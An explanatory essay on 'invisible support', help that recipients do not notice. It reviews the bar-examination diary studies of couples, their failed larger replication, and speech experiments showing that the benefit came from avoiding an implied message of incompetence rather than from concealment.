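# Invisible support: help that recipients do not notice, and whether a superintelligence should give it

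## What invisible support is and the puzzle it was meant to explain

Invisible support is help that its recipient does not notice, or notices without seeing it as help. A man who quietly takes over the housework while his wife prepares for an examination gives invisible support, and so does a friend who passes on advice while telling a story about herself. The idea comes from the psychology of stress and close relationships. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) proposed it to explain a puzzle. People who believe that help is available to them cope better with stress, but people who report getting help often cope no better, and in some studies are more distressed.

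A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could help people on a vast scale without their noticing. People may be wary of such help. Participants in *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of tools for supporting colleagues in online work, hesitated when systems acted on their own without explicit consent.

### The puzzle of received support

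The puzzle arises because researchers measure help in several ways, and the measures give conflicting results. Perceived availability of support is a person's belief that they could get help if they needed it. A questionnaire might ask whether they would have trouble finding someone to take them to the doctor. Received support is help that the recipient reports getting, typically measured with questions such as "How often did someone give, loan, or offer you money?" Provided support is help that the provider reports giving. Each measure can cover emotional support, which addresses feelings (listening, comfort, reassurance), or practical support, which addresses the problem itself (advice, information, doing a task).

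Perceived support, the belief that help is available, is associated with better mental health. Yeo, Lansford and Rudolph (2025), in *How does perceived social support relate to human thriving*, combined 604 studies and found an average correlation of .35 between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of .15 to .58. *Social support and psychological adjustment* (2025) pools 60 meta-analyses with more than 2.1 million participants and finds that perceived support is more strongly related to adjustment than received support is.

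A survey from the COVID-19 pandemic shows both halves of the puzzle in the same people. For *Impact of COVID-19 on psychological distress in subsequent stages of the pandemic*, Kaniasty and van der Meulen (2024) asked 1,245 Polish adults three times between July 2021 and August 2022 about their symptoms of depression and anxiety, the help they had received and the help they believed was available. Each time, people who believed that help was available reported less distress, while people who had received more help reported more distress. This held after the researchers controlled for pandemic hardships, other life events and people's confidence in their own coping. The associations were modest. In the first round, other things equal, distress was about 0.15 standard deviations higher in people one standard deviation above average in help received, and about 0.13 lower in people equally far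 above average in perceived availability.

People's belief that help is available is only loosely connected to the help they report receiving. Haber, Cohen and colleagues (2007), in *The relationship between self-reported received and perceived social support*, combined 23 studies that used both a standard checklist of specific helpful acts and a measure of perceived support. The average correlation was .35, so each measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Wethington and Kessler (1986) had already asked whether the belief works because it reflects real help or because it makes a difficult event look less threatening. In national survey data, they found that the belief generally predicted adjustment better than actual help did, with signs that actual help may work partly by strengthening the belief. Their data came from a single point in time, and they treated the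 result as provisional.

Gable, Gosnell and colleagues (2012), in *Safely Testing the Alarm*, argued that people learn whom they can count on largely from how others respond to their good news. They found that these responses predicted later belief in available help better than past help with troubles did. If they are right, someone whose help always goes unnoticed may ease particular difficulties but do little to make the recipient feel supported.

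Researchers have offered three main explanations for the poor record of received support. The first is that people under more stress get more help, so people who report receiving help tend to have been worse off already. The second is that providers give the wrong kind of help or give it clumsily. The third is that being helped lowers people's self-esteem by making them aware of a weakness.

People certainly get more help when they are stressed, but this does not seem to fully explain why receiving help is linked to more distress. *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress* (Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, 2009) describes how members of the research group generated artificial data in which distress attracted help and help did no harm. When they analyzed these data with the same kind of statistical model they used for real couples, the results did not wrongly indicate that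 help was harmful. Artificial data in which an outside event caused both distress and help posed more of a threat to their conclusions, but the group judged that this could not plausibly produce effects as large as those they had observed.

Received help does not always go with distress. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* tracked people's moods through daily life and found that recent practical help was associated with less negative mood, but a person's average level of practical help was not. Differences in how hard people's lives are can distort comparisons between people, but they have much less effect on comparisons between moments in one person's life.

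There is good evidence that help can go wrong. Kaniasty and van der Meulen also asked people how well the help had matched their needs and how skilfully others had given it, and those who rated it highly were less distressed. In the first round of the survey, people who thought the help poor were more distressed the more of it they received, while among people who thought it good, distress had no reliable relation to the amount. This difference between the groups did not appear in the later rounds. Psychologists often use the word responsiveness for much of what makes help good: how far it shows understanding, respect and care for the recipient.

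*Dysfunctional Social Support* (Semmer, Kälin and colleagues, 2025) describes threat to self-esteem as the leading explanation of why help backfires. It stresses that people watch so closely for signs of disapproval that merely recognizing help as help may make them feel that others think them incompetent.

All three explanations can be true at once, but the threat to self-esteem is the one that gives a provider a reason to hide help. If people simply get more help when they are more stressed, hiding it makes no difference. Hiding help of the wrong kind mostly doesn't fix it either.

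### The proposal of 2000

Building on that reason, Bolger and colleagues suggested that help benefits recipients but that noticing it makes them feel worse, and that the most effective help is therefore the kind they don't notice.

Suppose that an act of help lowers distress by an amount *b*, and that noticing it raises distress by *c*. Noticed help then changes distress by *c* − *b*. If *b* is 2 points on a mood scale and *c* is 3, unnoticed help lowers distress by 2 points and noticed help raises it by 1. Noticed help is worse than no help only when *c* exceeds *b*, so the proposal is consistent with studies that find a benefit, no effect or harm. Perceived availability does not add *c*, because a belief that help would come involves no act to notice.

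By the same arithmetic, earlier research might have misled because a researcher who asks only recipients about help learns only about *c* − *b*. To measure the benefit by itself, the researcher must ask the provider too. Bolger and colleagues did this in a diary study, in which both members of each couple kept daily diaries for weeks. Recipients failed to report many of the acts of help that their partners reported. These unreported acts were associated with better adjustment to a major stressor, but the same team's later and much larger study did not reproduce the result.

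Noticing help may hurt recipients in several ways. The help can imply that they cannot cope, leave them indebted to the provider, draw their attention back to the problem, or intrude on their sense of running their own lives. Concealing the help would spare them all of these effects, so the proposal does not depend on any one of them.

The explanation also assumes that help still benefits recipients who don't notice it. This is easy to accept for practical support, because washed dishes are clean whether or not the recipient notices that someone else washed them. It is harder to accept for emotional support, because comfort usually seems to work through the recipient's sense that someone cares. A person who doesn't notice the support may avoid the drawbacks of knowing they were helped, but may also go without the comfort.

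### What counts as invisible

*Visible and Invisible Social Support*, a review of the research, defines visible support as direct help that recipients recognise as help. Invisible support covers two situations. In one, the recipient never sees the act. For example, a husband does the laundry, pays the electricity bill and turns away a visitor, and his wife does not know that any of it needed doing. In the other, the recipient sees the act but does not take it as help. Someone who says "I always write the ending first, otherwise I run out of time" has given advice, but the listener hears a remark about the speaker's habits.

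This difference affects what the recipient could find out. The wife could discover the electricity bill and work out what happened. The listener has already heard all the advice, so the only thing left to find out is the speaker's intention.

Sometimes neither person counts the help as help. A woman may always cook on the evening her husband gets home late, out of habit or affection, and both of them might answer "no" if a researcher asked whether she had supported him that day. Shrout and colleagues note that researchers still know little about how people decide whether an act is supportive or merely loving.

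Most studies identify invisible support by comparing two people's reports, and the comparison sorts each day, or each act, as follows.

| | Recipient reports help | Recipient reports no help |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider reports help** | Visible support | Invisible support |
| **Provider reports no help** | Help that only the recipient counts | No help, or help that neither counts |

The woman's cooking falls in the bottom right-hand corner, along with days without any help. Comparing the two reports cannot distinguish them, however carefully both people answer.

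Other studies use ratings instead of yes-or-no answers and subtract the recipient's rating from the provider's. If a provider rates the help they gave at 4 and the recipient rates the help they got at 1, the day scores 3 for invisible support. If the recipient's rating is higher, researchers set the score to zero. *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management* reports critics' objection that invisible support may be only a hypothetical construct, because researchers calculate it and never observe it.

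The objection has force, because a mismatch between two reports can arise in other ways. A recipient who noticed and accepted help at breakfast may have forgotten it by evening. A provider may overstate their efforts, or may describe an ordinary kindness as deliberate support when filling in a questionnaire. All of these cases are counted as invisible support, although none of them involves help that went unnoticed at the time. Laboratory studies can avoid part of the problem, since observers can watch the help as it happens and code how direct it is.

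### Five points at which help can enter

How easily help goes unnoticed depends a good deal on when it comes. A provider can step in at roughly five points, from before a stressful event begins until the person asks for help. Suppose Maria has applied for a job and Tom is her partner.

1. Tom can prevent the demand. He speaks to a former colleague at the firm, who recommends Maria so warmly that the firm offers her the job without an interview. She never learns that there might have been one.
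2. He can prevent the demand from seeming stressful. The interview goes ahead, but Tom has mentioned over dinner that this firm's interviews are relaxed conversations. Maria takes this for gossip and does not worry.
3. He can help before she feels unable to cope. Maria is nervous but expects to manage. Tom does her share of the housework that week, and she finds that she has her evenings free to prepare.
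4. He can help before she asks. Maria now doubts that she can do it and has told nobody. Tom sees her reading the same page again and again, and asks her, as if from curiosity, to explain her last project to him. She rehearses her answers without thinking of it as a rehearsal.
5. He can help on request. Maria asks Tom to play the interviewer. She has named the help herself, so it cannot be invisible.

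Help becomes harder to give unnoticed as the event unfolds. The harm from noticing it probably changes too. While Maria still expects to manage, an open offer to coach her could make her start to doubt that she will. By the time she asks for help, she has admitted that she needs it, and Tom's agreeing to give it adds little to what she already believes about herself.

The later points are easier to study than the earlier ones. Shrout and colleagues used diaries to ask both partners about support "for a worry, problem, or difficulty in the past 24 hours". If Tom's remark over dinner kept Maria from worrying, she has nothing to report, and Tom may not count the remark as support. Such diaries therefore mainly test help with troubles the recipient already has, and can reveal little about help that prevents trouble.

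## Diary studies of couples before the bar examination

The idea that unnoticed help works best came out of a study of 68 couples in which one partner, a recent law school graduate, was preparing for the New York State bar examination. The graduates had to pass it before they could practise law there. An examination like this suits research on help because researchers know the date months ahead and can begin their questions before the pressure builds. They can also compare people who face the same stressor at the same time.

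Bolger and colleagues analyzed 32 days of diaries that both partners kept during the month before the examination. Examinees rated their moods and answered one yes-or-no question about whether their partner had given them emotional support, and the partners answered one about whether they had given any. The study's findings about invisible support depend entirely on those two answers, which don't record what the partner did, how often, or how well.

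### What the 2000 study found

Bolger and colleagues wanted to know whether support on one day predicted how the examinee's mood would change by the next. They used a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several things contributes to an outcome. In simplified form, the regression for depressed mood was:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + m·D(t) + r·R(t) + g·G(t) + error

D(t) is the examinee's depressed mood on day t, so the left-hand side is the change in mood from one day to the next. R(t) is 1 if the examinee reported receiving emotional support on day t, and G(t) is 1 if the partner reported giving it. Otherwise, each is 0. The coefficient r is the extra change in depression after a day on which the examinee reported support, and g is the extra change after a day on which the partner reported giving it, each with the other person's answer held constant. The constant a is the expected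 change when neither reported support and the examinee's mood was average.

The term m·D(t) accounts for today's mood, so the regression compares days on which examinees felt equally bad. Otherwise, comfort could seem to do harm, because an examinee who feels dreadful tonight may get more comfort tonight and also feel worse than usual tomorrow.

In the last week before the examination, a was 0.07, r was +0.11 and g was −0.16. The expected change in depression after each kind of day is the sum of the numbers that apply to that day.

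| | Examinee reports receiving support | Examinee reports none |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner reports giving support** | 0.07 + 0.11 − 0.16 = +0.02 | 0.07 − 0.16 = −0.09 |
| **Partner reports giving none** | 0.07 + 0.11 = +0.18 | +0.07 |

Examinees' depression fell only after days on which the partner reported giving support and the examinee did not report getting any. Invisible support takes its name from this result.

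The evidence that depression fell after days of unnoticed support is weaker than the table suggests. The drop of 0.09 had a p-value of .088, which means that if there were no real change, a change at least this large would still turn up about 9 times in 100. Psychologists usually require fewer than 5. The difference from days on which nobody reported support is larger, at 0.16, but nearly half of it comes from a rise in depression after those days. For anxiety, only the increase associated with support that recipients noticed was statistically significant, so there is little evidence that unnoticed support reduced anxiety.

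Bolger and colleagues also tested for an interaction between the two reports and found no evidence that a partner's support did more good on days when the examinee didn't notice it. This is compatible with their proposal, in which the benefit of help and the harm of noticing it add together. But it means that "invisible support" in this study is an inference from two separate effects, and the inference would fail if either effect came from something other than help and the noticing of help. The absence of an interaction is also weak evidence, because 68 couples is a small sample for detecting one.

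In the notation used earlier, the benefit of help *b* was 0.16 and the harm from noticing it *c* was 0.11. Because *b* is larger, help that both partners reported was slightly better than no help. Depression rose by 0.02 after days with such help and by 0.07 after days without support. The study suggests that these examinees would have been better off still had they not noticed the help, but it gives no reason to think they would have been better off without that help.

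The worst days were those on which the examinee reported support and the partner did not, and the proposal explains less about these days. The partner may have done something kind without thinking of it as help, or the examinee may have been so distressed that an ordinary remark felt like help. If the second explanation is right, reporting support is partly a sign of a bad day, and some of the apparent harm from noticing help is due to the bad day.

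### How far the partners agreed

The partners gave the same answer on 61% of days, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 51%, given how often the examinees and partners in the published table said "yes". Two people who each say "yes" on about half the days will agree about half the time even if their answers are unrelated.

A statistic called kappa expresses how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

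kappa = (0.61 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.2

This calculation is rough because it pools all the couples' days into one table. Some couples talk about support often and others rarely, and these differences create agreement in a pooled table even if the two diaries within each couple are unrelated. Agreement within couples could be even weaker.

The weak agreement between examinees' and partners' reports helps explain why earlier researchers, who asked only recipients, found that help looked harmful. On days when examinees reported support, their partners were only about 20 percentage points more likely to report giving it than on other days. The examinees' reports would therefore reflect nearly all the harm of noticing help but only a fifth of the benefit of receiving it. For depression, a study that asked only examinees would have found that support went with a rise of roughly 0.11 − (0.2 ×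 0.16), or about 0.08.

But forgetful or exaggerated answers would also produce weak agreement. How these errors affect the result depends on whether they are related to mood.

If examinees forgot at random some of the help they had noticed, the measured benefit of invisible help would be smaller than the real one. For example, if they had noticed and then forgotten the help on a quarter of the supposedly invisible days, those days would belong with the visible ones, when depression rose by 0.02. Depression on the truly invisible days must then have fallen by about 0.13 for the average change across all the supposedly invisible days to be −0.09.

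Random error cannot easily explain why the two reports had opposite associations with mood, either. If both diaries were noisy records of the same acts, and those acts had a single effect on mood, both coefficients would have the same sign, each weaker than the true effect. An examinee's "yes" must therefore differ from a partner's "yes" in some way, and the proposal offers one possible difference.

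Errors that vary with mood are more serious, because they can produce the pattern with no invisible support at all. Suppose a partner comforts an examinee over a bad practice test on two different mornings, and the examinee notices both times. On one day the worry fades by lunchtime, and that evening the examinee can't recall any help with a worry. On the other day the worry grows, and the examinee remembers the comfort well. The partner reports giving support on both days, so the diaries show invisible support followed by a good day and visible support followed by a bad one, although the comfort was the same. Adjusting for that evening's mood removes much of this difference but perhaps not all of it, since a faded worry may predict a better next day than the evening's mood alone would.

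The partner's memory can mislead in the same way. A couple who spend a pleasant evening together may well wake up happier. If the partner later ticks "yes" for support and the examinee ticks "no", the evening counts as invisible help.

If the team had asked a second question about the same help, they could have estimated how much random error the answers contained. They could do this for mood because they measured each mood with several items. In the later study, the reliability of day-to-day changes in mood was between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 would mean no random error. They measured each kind of support with only one item, so they could not estimate the error in the weakest measure in the design.

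### Anger, fatigue and practical support

The 2000 paper covered anxiety and depression, and only emotional support. In *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment*, Shrout, Herman and Bolger (2006) studied the same 68 couples and added anger, fatigue, vigor (how cheerful and lively the examinees felt) and reports of practical support.

Emotional support that the examinees reported receiving was followed by more anger, anxiety and depression the next day. Unnoticed emotional support had a narrower benefit, and the team found no evidence that it reduced anger or fatigue or increased vigor.

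The results for practical support were different. When partners reported giving it, examinees were less tired and more vigorous the next day. When examinees reported receiving it, none of the five moods was significantly worse. So practical help seems to have benefited examinees, with no detectable harm from noticing it. The 2006 abstract describes the results as consistent with the view that help works best when the recipient does not recognize it. For practical support, that view goes beyond the evidence, since a partner who cooks dinner gains nothing by concealing it if noticing does no harm.

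Five moods, two kinds of support and two people reporting make twenty possible associations, and about one of them would look significant at the usual threshold by chance. Emotional support was linked to worse mood more often than that, but the links all came from the same examinees, and a person who is anxious on a given day is often angry and depressed as well, so they are closer to one finding than to three.

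### Whether distress brings the help

Couples in a diary study decide when to help, and they probably help most when things are going badly. Seidman, Shrout and Bolger (2006) ran the simulations described earlier, in which outside events threatened the results more than distress that attracts help did. Such events can bias the results in either direction. The approach of the examination increases both support and distress, which makes support look harmful. On weekends, couples spend more time together, report more support and feel better, which makes support look helpful. The 2006 analysis adjusted for the number of days left and for weekends, and the pattern of the 2000 study remained more or less intact.

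These checks were only partly reassuring. Invisible support rests on two effects, a harm and a benefit, and as Shrout and colleagues describe the simulations, they tested only whether the harm could be spurious. They did not rule out a third cause, such as the pleasant evening above, for the benefit, the −0.16 attached to the partner's report. The team dismissed outside events because the effects in the real data were large, and that reasoning holds only as long as the effects stay large.

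### The larger study

The same group then repeated the study with more couples. In the summers of 2001, 2002 and 2003 they approached more than 100 law schools in the continental United States, and through those that agreed they contacted over 15,000 students. Eligible couples had lived together or been married for at least six months, and only one partner was taking the July examination. Shrout and colleagues collected usable diaries from 312 examinees and 310 partners, more than four times as many examinees as in the original sample. Nearly 30% of people who take these examinations fail, the results are public, and many of the examinees needed to pass to get or keep a job.

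Each couple received $150 to fill in diaries for the five weeks before the examination, its two days, and the week after. They now rated their moods twice a day, on waking and in the evening, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers dropped every diary that a participant admitted to filling in on the wrong day, which left 88% of the diaries. They still used one yes-or-no question about emotional support and one about practical support.

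The researchers began with the same statistical model as in the 2006 paper, predicting each evening's mood from the previous day's support. The 2000 pattern for depression did not appear. Examinees who reported receiving emotional support tended to be more depressed (+0.065), anxious (+0.092) and tired (+0.104) the next evening, but none of these differences was statistically significant, and these examinees were also significantly more vigorous (+0.092). There was perhaps a trace of harm from noticing help, but no sign of a benefit from giving it. When partners reported giving emotional support, examinees were significantly more anxious (+0.097) and more tired (+0.104) the following evening.

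One possible reason was the long gap between the support and the measurement. A day of revision, phone calls and quarrels might hide the effect of support given the evening before. The team therefore looked at mood the next morning, after little more than a night's sleep, and then at mood on the evening of the same day. If anything, the result became clearer, and it went against the invisible-support hypothesis.

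| Examinee's mood after the partner reported giving emotional support | Next morning | Same evening |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | +0.119 | +0.079 |
| Anxiety | +0.107 | +0.051 |
| Anger | +0.071 | +0.052 |
| Fatigue | +0.156 | +0.058 |

All eight associations were statistically significant after controlling for whether the examinee had reported receiving support. They were small (0.119 is about 3% of the length of the scale), but the estimate for depression on the same evening was fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.11. In the 2000 study, by contrast, a partner's report of giving support was associated with depression that was 0.16 lower the next day.

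The support that examinees reported receiving looked mostly harmless, contrary to expectation. None of it predicted a significantly worse mood the next morning. On the same evening, examinees who reported emotional support were less angry (−0.052) and more vigorous (+0.055), with a weak tendency towards more anxiety. They seem to have gained most on days when they had also supported their partner, when receiving support went with a further drop of 0.082 in anger and 0.123 in fatigue. This fits the idea that help hurts partly by making people feel indebted. It also suggests letting recipients return support rather than concealing it from them, since they can hardly return a favour they don't know about.

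Practical support again did better than emotional support. When partners reported giving it, examinees were less depressed the same evening (−0.055), and when examinees reported receiving it, they were more vigorous (+0.061). The one sign of harm was that examinees were more anxious on the evening after they received practical support.

Partners notice trouble and respond to it, so the larger study does not justify reversing the 2000 result and concluding that unnoticed comfort makes people miserable. The next-morning and same-evening analyses adjusted for the examinee's mood on waking that day, so they could not fully allow for an afternoon disaster that caused both the comfort and the low mood. The same-evening analysis also included a count of the day's stressors, but a count treats a lost set of notes and a row with one's mother as equal. The next-evening analysis handles this problem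 better because it adjusted for mood on the evening of the support, and it found harm only in anxiety and fatigue. The larger study's reliable result is that the benefit of provided emotional support, which the idea of invisible support depends on, did not appear in any of the three analyses.

The group checked the diaries for contamination and found that, as expected, bad moods increased as the examination approached, eased at weekends and got worse on days with more stressors. When they refined the model, for example by leaving out the two examination days, the effects of the previous day's support remained weak or absent. They also put each day's support and the previous day's into the same regression, which gave twenty possible effects of the previous day's support on mood. One was significant, about what chance would produce. They concluded that the effects of daily support are mostly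 short-lived, and that an apparent next-day effect may arise because couples who exchange support on one day tend to do so on the next.

In their earlier papers they had suggested that emotional support might have special benefits when the recipient was unaware of it. They wrote that the new results led them to "back off from this simple take home message". Emotional support that providers reported was associated with worse outcomes on average, whether or not the recipient had recognized it. They still thought that well-meant help can backfire and that unobtrusive help might be one form of skilful help. But they doubted that researchers could detect skill by statistically adjusting one person's yes-or-no answer for the other's, because the adjustment mixes real differences in what people noticed with ordinary reporting errors.

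Chance is the simplest explanation for why the two studies disagreed. An estimate from 68 couples can vary widely from one sample to the next, and striking estimates are more likely to be published and followed up than dull ones. The couples may also have differed. The larger sample consisted of volunteers from across the country and seems to have leaned towards people who were satisfied with their relationships, which may have made support less threatening. This could explain why noticing help did less harm. It does not easily explain the missing benefit, since happy couples should be good at comforting each other.

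Shrout and colleagues put more weight on variation between couples. A regression of this kind estimates both the average effect and how much individuals vary around it, and for several moods they varied considerably. Some examinees did better after receiving emotional support and others did worse, which an average close to zero hides. Gleason and others had earlier found in the same data that receiving support went with both feeling closer to one's partner and being in a worse mood, partly because different people had the two reactions and partly because some people had both. If so, a rule that help should go unnoticed would suit some couples and deprive others of the closeness. But the diaries do not show which couples are which, and nobody should treat the variation as saving the original finding until someone can predict who benefits.

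The study also bears on the puzzle that invisible support was meant to solve. Over the whole period, examinees who received support on more days were in no better or worse a mood than those who received it on fewer. The team had not asked examinees whether they believed help was available, so it could not test whether that belief predicted mood better.

### Later studies of couples

Later studies of invisible support in couples facing other difficulties have not consistently supported either bar-examination study. In a diary study of 67 cohabiting couples, Maisel and Gable (2009) found that support, whether noticed or not, was associated with less sadness and anxiety only when it was responsive.

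Other studies cast doubt on either the benefit to recipients of a partner's support or the harm of knowing they received it. In *We Feel Good*, a diary study of romantic couples, people who gave their partner more support than usual felt better that day, by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their partner's positive mood barely changed (0.002, not significantly different from zero). In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, women who reported receiving more support had fewer depressive symptoms, and men showed no significant relation between the two. *Differential effects of received social support and mental health symptomology on affect* also found that reports of receiving emotional and practical support were both associated with more positive mood.

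The most favourable recent evidence concerns blood sugar. *Psychosocial predictors of short-term glucose among people with diabetes* found a single study that linked daily social contact to glucose in type 2 diabetes. On days when partners influenced patients' health behaviour without the patients noticing, average glucose was better and glucose stayed in the target range for longer. Glucose is a more objective outcome than mood because a patient's memory cannot distort it. But steering someone's diet differs from comforting them, and a lower glucose reading does not mean the person felt better. One study is also limited evidence.

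Whether the recipient notices help can also matter to the person giving it. *Short- and long-term effects of support visibility* (2021) examined people who gave practical help to a spouse with a chronic health problem. Giving such help can wear a spouse down, but the findings suggest that it did so less when the patient was aware of it. A diary study that tracks only the recipient's mood misses this drawback of invisible support.

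Some favourable results for invisible support are hard to interpret because of how researchers count it. *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management* explains that many of these studies combine the two partners' reports into a single invisible-support score for each day. Suppose that a partner's help lowers depression by 0.16 whether or not the recipient notices it. With the same starting point as in the 2000 study, depression would change by −0.09 after days with help and by +0.07 after days without it. Invisible-support days would still look better than the average of all other days, because nobody helped on many of those other days. To show that being unaware matters, a study has to compare unnoticed help with noticed help, or at least estimate the effects of the two partners' reports separately, as the bar-examination studies did.

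*Visible and Invisible Social Support* nevertheless assumes that invisible support is "often more beneficial" than visible support and asks why. The examination diaries on their own do not justify that assumption. The study that found the pattern was small, and a much larger study by the same research group, using nearly the same method, did not find it. Any evidence for the claim must come mainly from studies in which researchers watched the help being given or gave it themselves.

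## Speech experiments and the message that the recipient is incompetent

Diary studies cannot show whether help changed the recipient's mood, because couples decide for themselves when to help. An experimenter can randomly assign who gets help. Bolger and Amarel (2007) did this in three experiments, published as *Effects of Social Support Visibility on Adjustment to Stress*. The first two seemed to confirm that unnoticed help works best. The third examined how noticed and unnoticed help differed, and its results suggested that going unnoticed had little to do with the benefit.

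### How the experiments worked

The participants were women students who expected to give a graded speech. Each met an actor who followed a script and posed as a fellow student. While the participant waited for her turn, the actor either offered support or did not.

When the support was advice, the actor in the visible version told the participant how to approach the speech. In the invisible version, she spoke to the experimenter while the participant stood by and heard everything. She said that she could use some help herself, then phrased the same advice as a question, as if checking whether she had the right idea.

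The participant knew what the actor had said but had no reason to think it was meant for her. Bolger and Amarel did not test help that happens out of the recipient's sight.

Participants rated their distress from 0 to 10, and the outcome was how much it rose as the speech approached. This design removes the main weaknesses of the diaries. Participants who were having a bad day could not get more help because of it, since the script fixed what the actor did. The classification of help as visible or invisible also did not depend on two people remembering the same evening the same way.

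### The first two experiments

The final sample of Study 1 had only 31 women. Distress rose by 3.13 points among those who got visible support and by 1.05 among those who got invisible support. A gap of two points on a ten-point scale is large, but to tell whether the invisible support calmed people or the visible support upset them, researchers need to compare both groups with a third that gets no support.

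Study 2, with 86 women, included a group that received no support. Distress rose by 0.87 points after invisible support, 1.65 after no support and 2.22 after visible support. The 2000 proposal predicts this order.

The differences between each kind of support and no support are uncertain, however. The difference of 0.78 between invisible support and no support had a p-value of .159, well short of the usual standard for significance. This implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in such a difference) of about 0.55, so the data are compatible with anything from a benefit of 1.9 points to a harm of 0.3. If the three groups were of similar size, roughly the same standard error applies to the other comparisons. Visible support was then only about one standard error worse than no support, and about two and a half worse than invisible support. So the women who got visible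 support were very probably more distressed than those who got invisible support, but the experiment could not establish that either group differed from women who got no support.

The evidence is also weaker for comfort than for advice. Moll, Rees and Freeman summarize the speech experiments in *Enacted support and golf-putting performance*. By their account, invisible advice lowered distress compared with both visible advice and no support, while neither visible nor invisible emotional support differed from no support.

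In the notation used earlier, *b*, the benefit of help, was 0.78 in Study 2, and *c*, the harm of noticing it, was 1.35. Because *c* was larger, noticed help was worse than no help, unlike in the first bar-examination study. Interpreting *b* and *c* this way assumes that the help itself produced the benefit and that noticing it produced the harm. Study 3 tested both assumptions.

### Five versions of the same situation

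The visible and invisible scripts differed in more than whether the participant recognised the help. A stranger who tells you how to give your speech implies that you look as though you need telling. The message of incompetence is this suggestion, carried by an act of help, that the recipient cannot cope. The invisible script contained no such suggestion. In that script the actor also admitted that she needed help herself, which may make a nervous participant feel better about her own chances, however good or bad the advice is. Psychologists call this kind of effect social comparison.

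Bolger and Amarel therefore divided 150 women among five conditions. Two repeated the earlier scripts for visible and invisible advice. In a third, the actor gave the advice openly but told the participant that she did not need help. In a fourth, the actor addressed the advice to the experimenter without saying that she herself needed help. In the fifth, participants got no advice.

Distress rose most, by 1.86 points, after the ordinary visible advice, and least, by 0.17, after the ordinary invisible advice. It rose by between 0.77 and 0.91 points in the other three conditions.

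| Comparison | Approximate difference in the rise in distress |
|---|---|
| Ordinary visible advice, compared with no advice | 1.0 higher |
| Ordinary invisible advice, compared with no advice | 0.7 lower |
| Visible advice with "you don't need help", compared with ordinary visible advice | 1.0 lower |
| Invisible advice without the actor's admission, compared with ordinary invisible advice | 0.7 higher |
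| Visible advice with "you don't need help", compared with invisible advice without the admission | None |
| Invisible advice without the admission, compared with no advice | None |

In the third comparison, open advice no longer harmed the participant when the actor said that she did not need help, although she could still see that she was being advised. The fourth comparison concerns the benefit. Indirect advice no longer calmed the participant when the actor did not admit that she herself needed help, although the advice was just as indirect.

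The last two rows show the results when Bolger and Amarel removed both extra messages. Visibility alone made no significant difference (p = .915). Advice alone had no measurable effect either, since women who heard it without any admission from the actor were about as distressed as women who heard no advice. Bolger and Amarel concluded that support worked when it avoided implying that the recipient was not up to the task, and that invisibility itself was not what made it work.

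This account is better supported than the original one, but it has a weakness. Telling a nervous speaker that she doesn't need help cancels the implied insult, but it also compliments her, and the compliment may calm her by itself. Suppose that open advice raises distress by half a point whatever the adviser says, and that the compliment lowers it by half a point. The result would look just like the one in the table, even though visible help still did harm. To rule this out, researchers would need a condition in which the actor gives open advice that implies nothing about the participant's competence, and such a script is hard to write.

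The finding of no difference is also weakened by the small groups. With about 30 women in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of half a point. Bolger and Amarel can say with more confidence that changing a sentence or two in the script changed the results by as much as a point, while switching from open to indirect advice, with those sentences removed, changed them by almost nothing.

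### How much of the harm the message explains

Bolger and Amarel also asked participants how the support had made them feel about their competence, and used the answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They first estimated how much more incompetent visible support made women feel. They then estimated how much more distressed women were for each extra point of felt incompetence, among women who got the same kind of support. Multiplying the two estimates gives the increase in distress associated with feeling incompetent, which was about 45% of the total increase from visible support.

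That is a substantial share, but the analysis is less secure than the experiment around it, because only the script was randomly assigned. A woman who was already frightened of the speech may have felt incompetent because of her fear, and in that case the analysis wrongly attributes some of her distress to the message. The share could also be too low, because a few ratings measure a feeling imperfectly, and imperfect measurement of the intermediate step usually makes its share look smaller than it is.

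The 45% is also hard to reconcile with Study 3, where telling the participant that she needed no help removed all of the extra distress. The ratings may have captured only part of the message, or the actor's reassurance may have been comforting in itself, as suggested above. Both results indicate that the message matters, but they leave open whether it accounts for about half of the harm or nearly all of it.

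Study 3 also counts against the suggestion by Semmer and colleagues that merely recognising help may be enough to cause the harm. When the actor added her reassurance, the advice was still conspicuous, but the harm disappeared. People who recognise help may often take it to mean that they are incompetent, but a careful helper can apparently give noticeable help without sending that message.

### Experiments that measured the body's response

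If visible support does harm by implying that the recipient is incompetent, visible support without that implication should be as good as invisible support. Kirsch (2012), in *Effects of social support visibility on cardiovascular and emotional responses*, tested this with 73 women undergraduates who, like Bolger and Amarel's participants, were waiting to give a speech. A woman working for the experimenter gave them visible support, invisible support or none. Kirsch designed both kinds of support to avoid negative judgements of the participant and comparisons between her and the helper. She also measured how strongly the participants' hearts and blood vessels reacted to the stress.

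Both kinds of support dampened that reaction, and visibility made no difference. This fits the conclusion of Study 3 and adds a measure that doesn't depend on what participants are willing to say about their feelings. But the support had no effect on negative emotions. Perhaps the emotional differences in the earlier experiments came entirely from the messages that Kirsch had removed, or perhaps 73 women, split into three groups, were too few to reveal a modest effect on mood.

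Kirsch and her supervisor, Barbara Lehman, later published a journal article comparing visible and invisible support. Moll and colleagues list the article among studies that show the benefits of giving advice invisibly, but in the thesis, support without evaluation helped "regardless of visibility". Readers who know the experiment only through later citations could easily take it as evidence that help should go unnoticed.

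Bowen (2013) used a similar task in a second thesis, *Does Choice Moderate the Effects of Received Social Support on Cardiovascular Reactivity?*, to test whether support does harm mainly when the recipient has no say in it. Some of the 118 participants were led to feel that they had a choice, and some received support during the speech task. Having a choice made no difference. Participants who received support had somewhat stronger cardiovascular reactions than those who did not, the opposite of what Kirsch found, but the difference fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance, with p-values just under .08. The two groups did not differ on the psychological measures.

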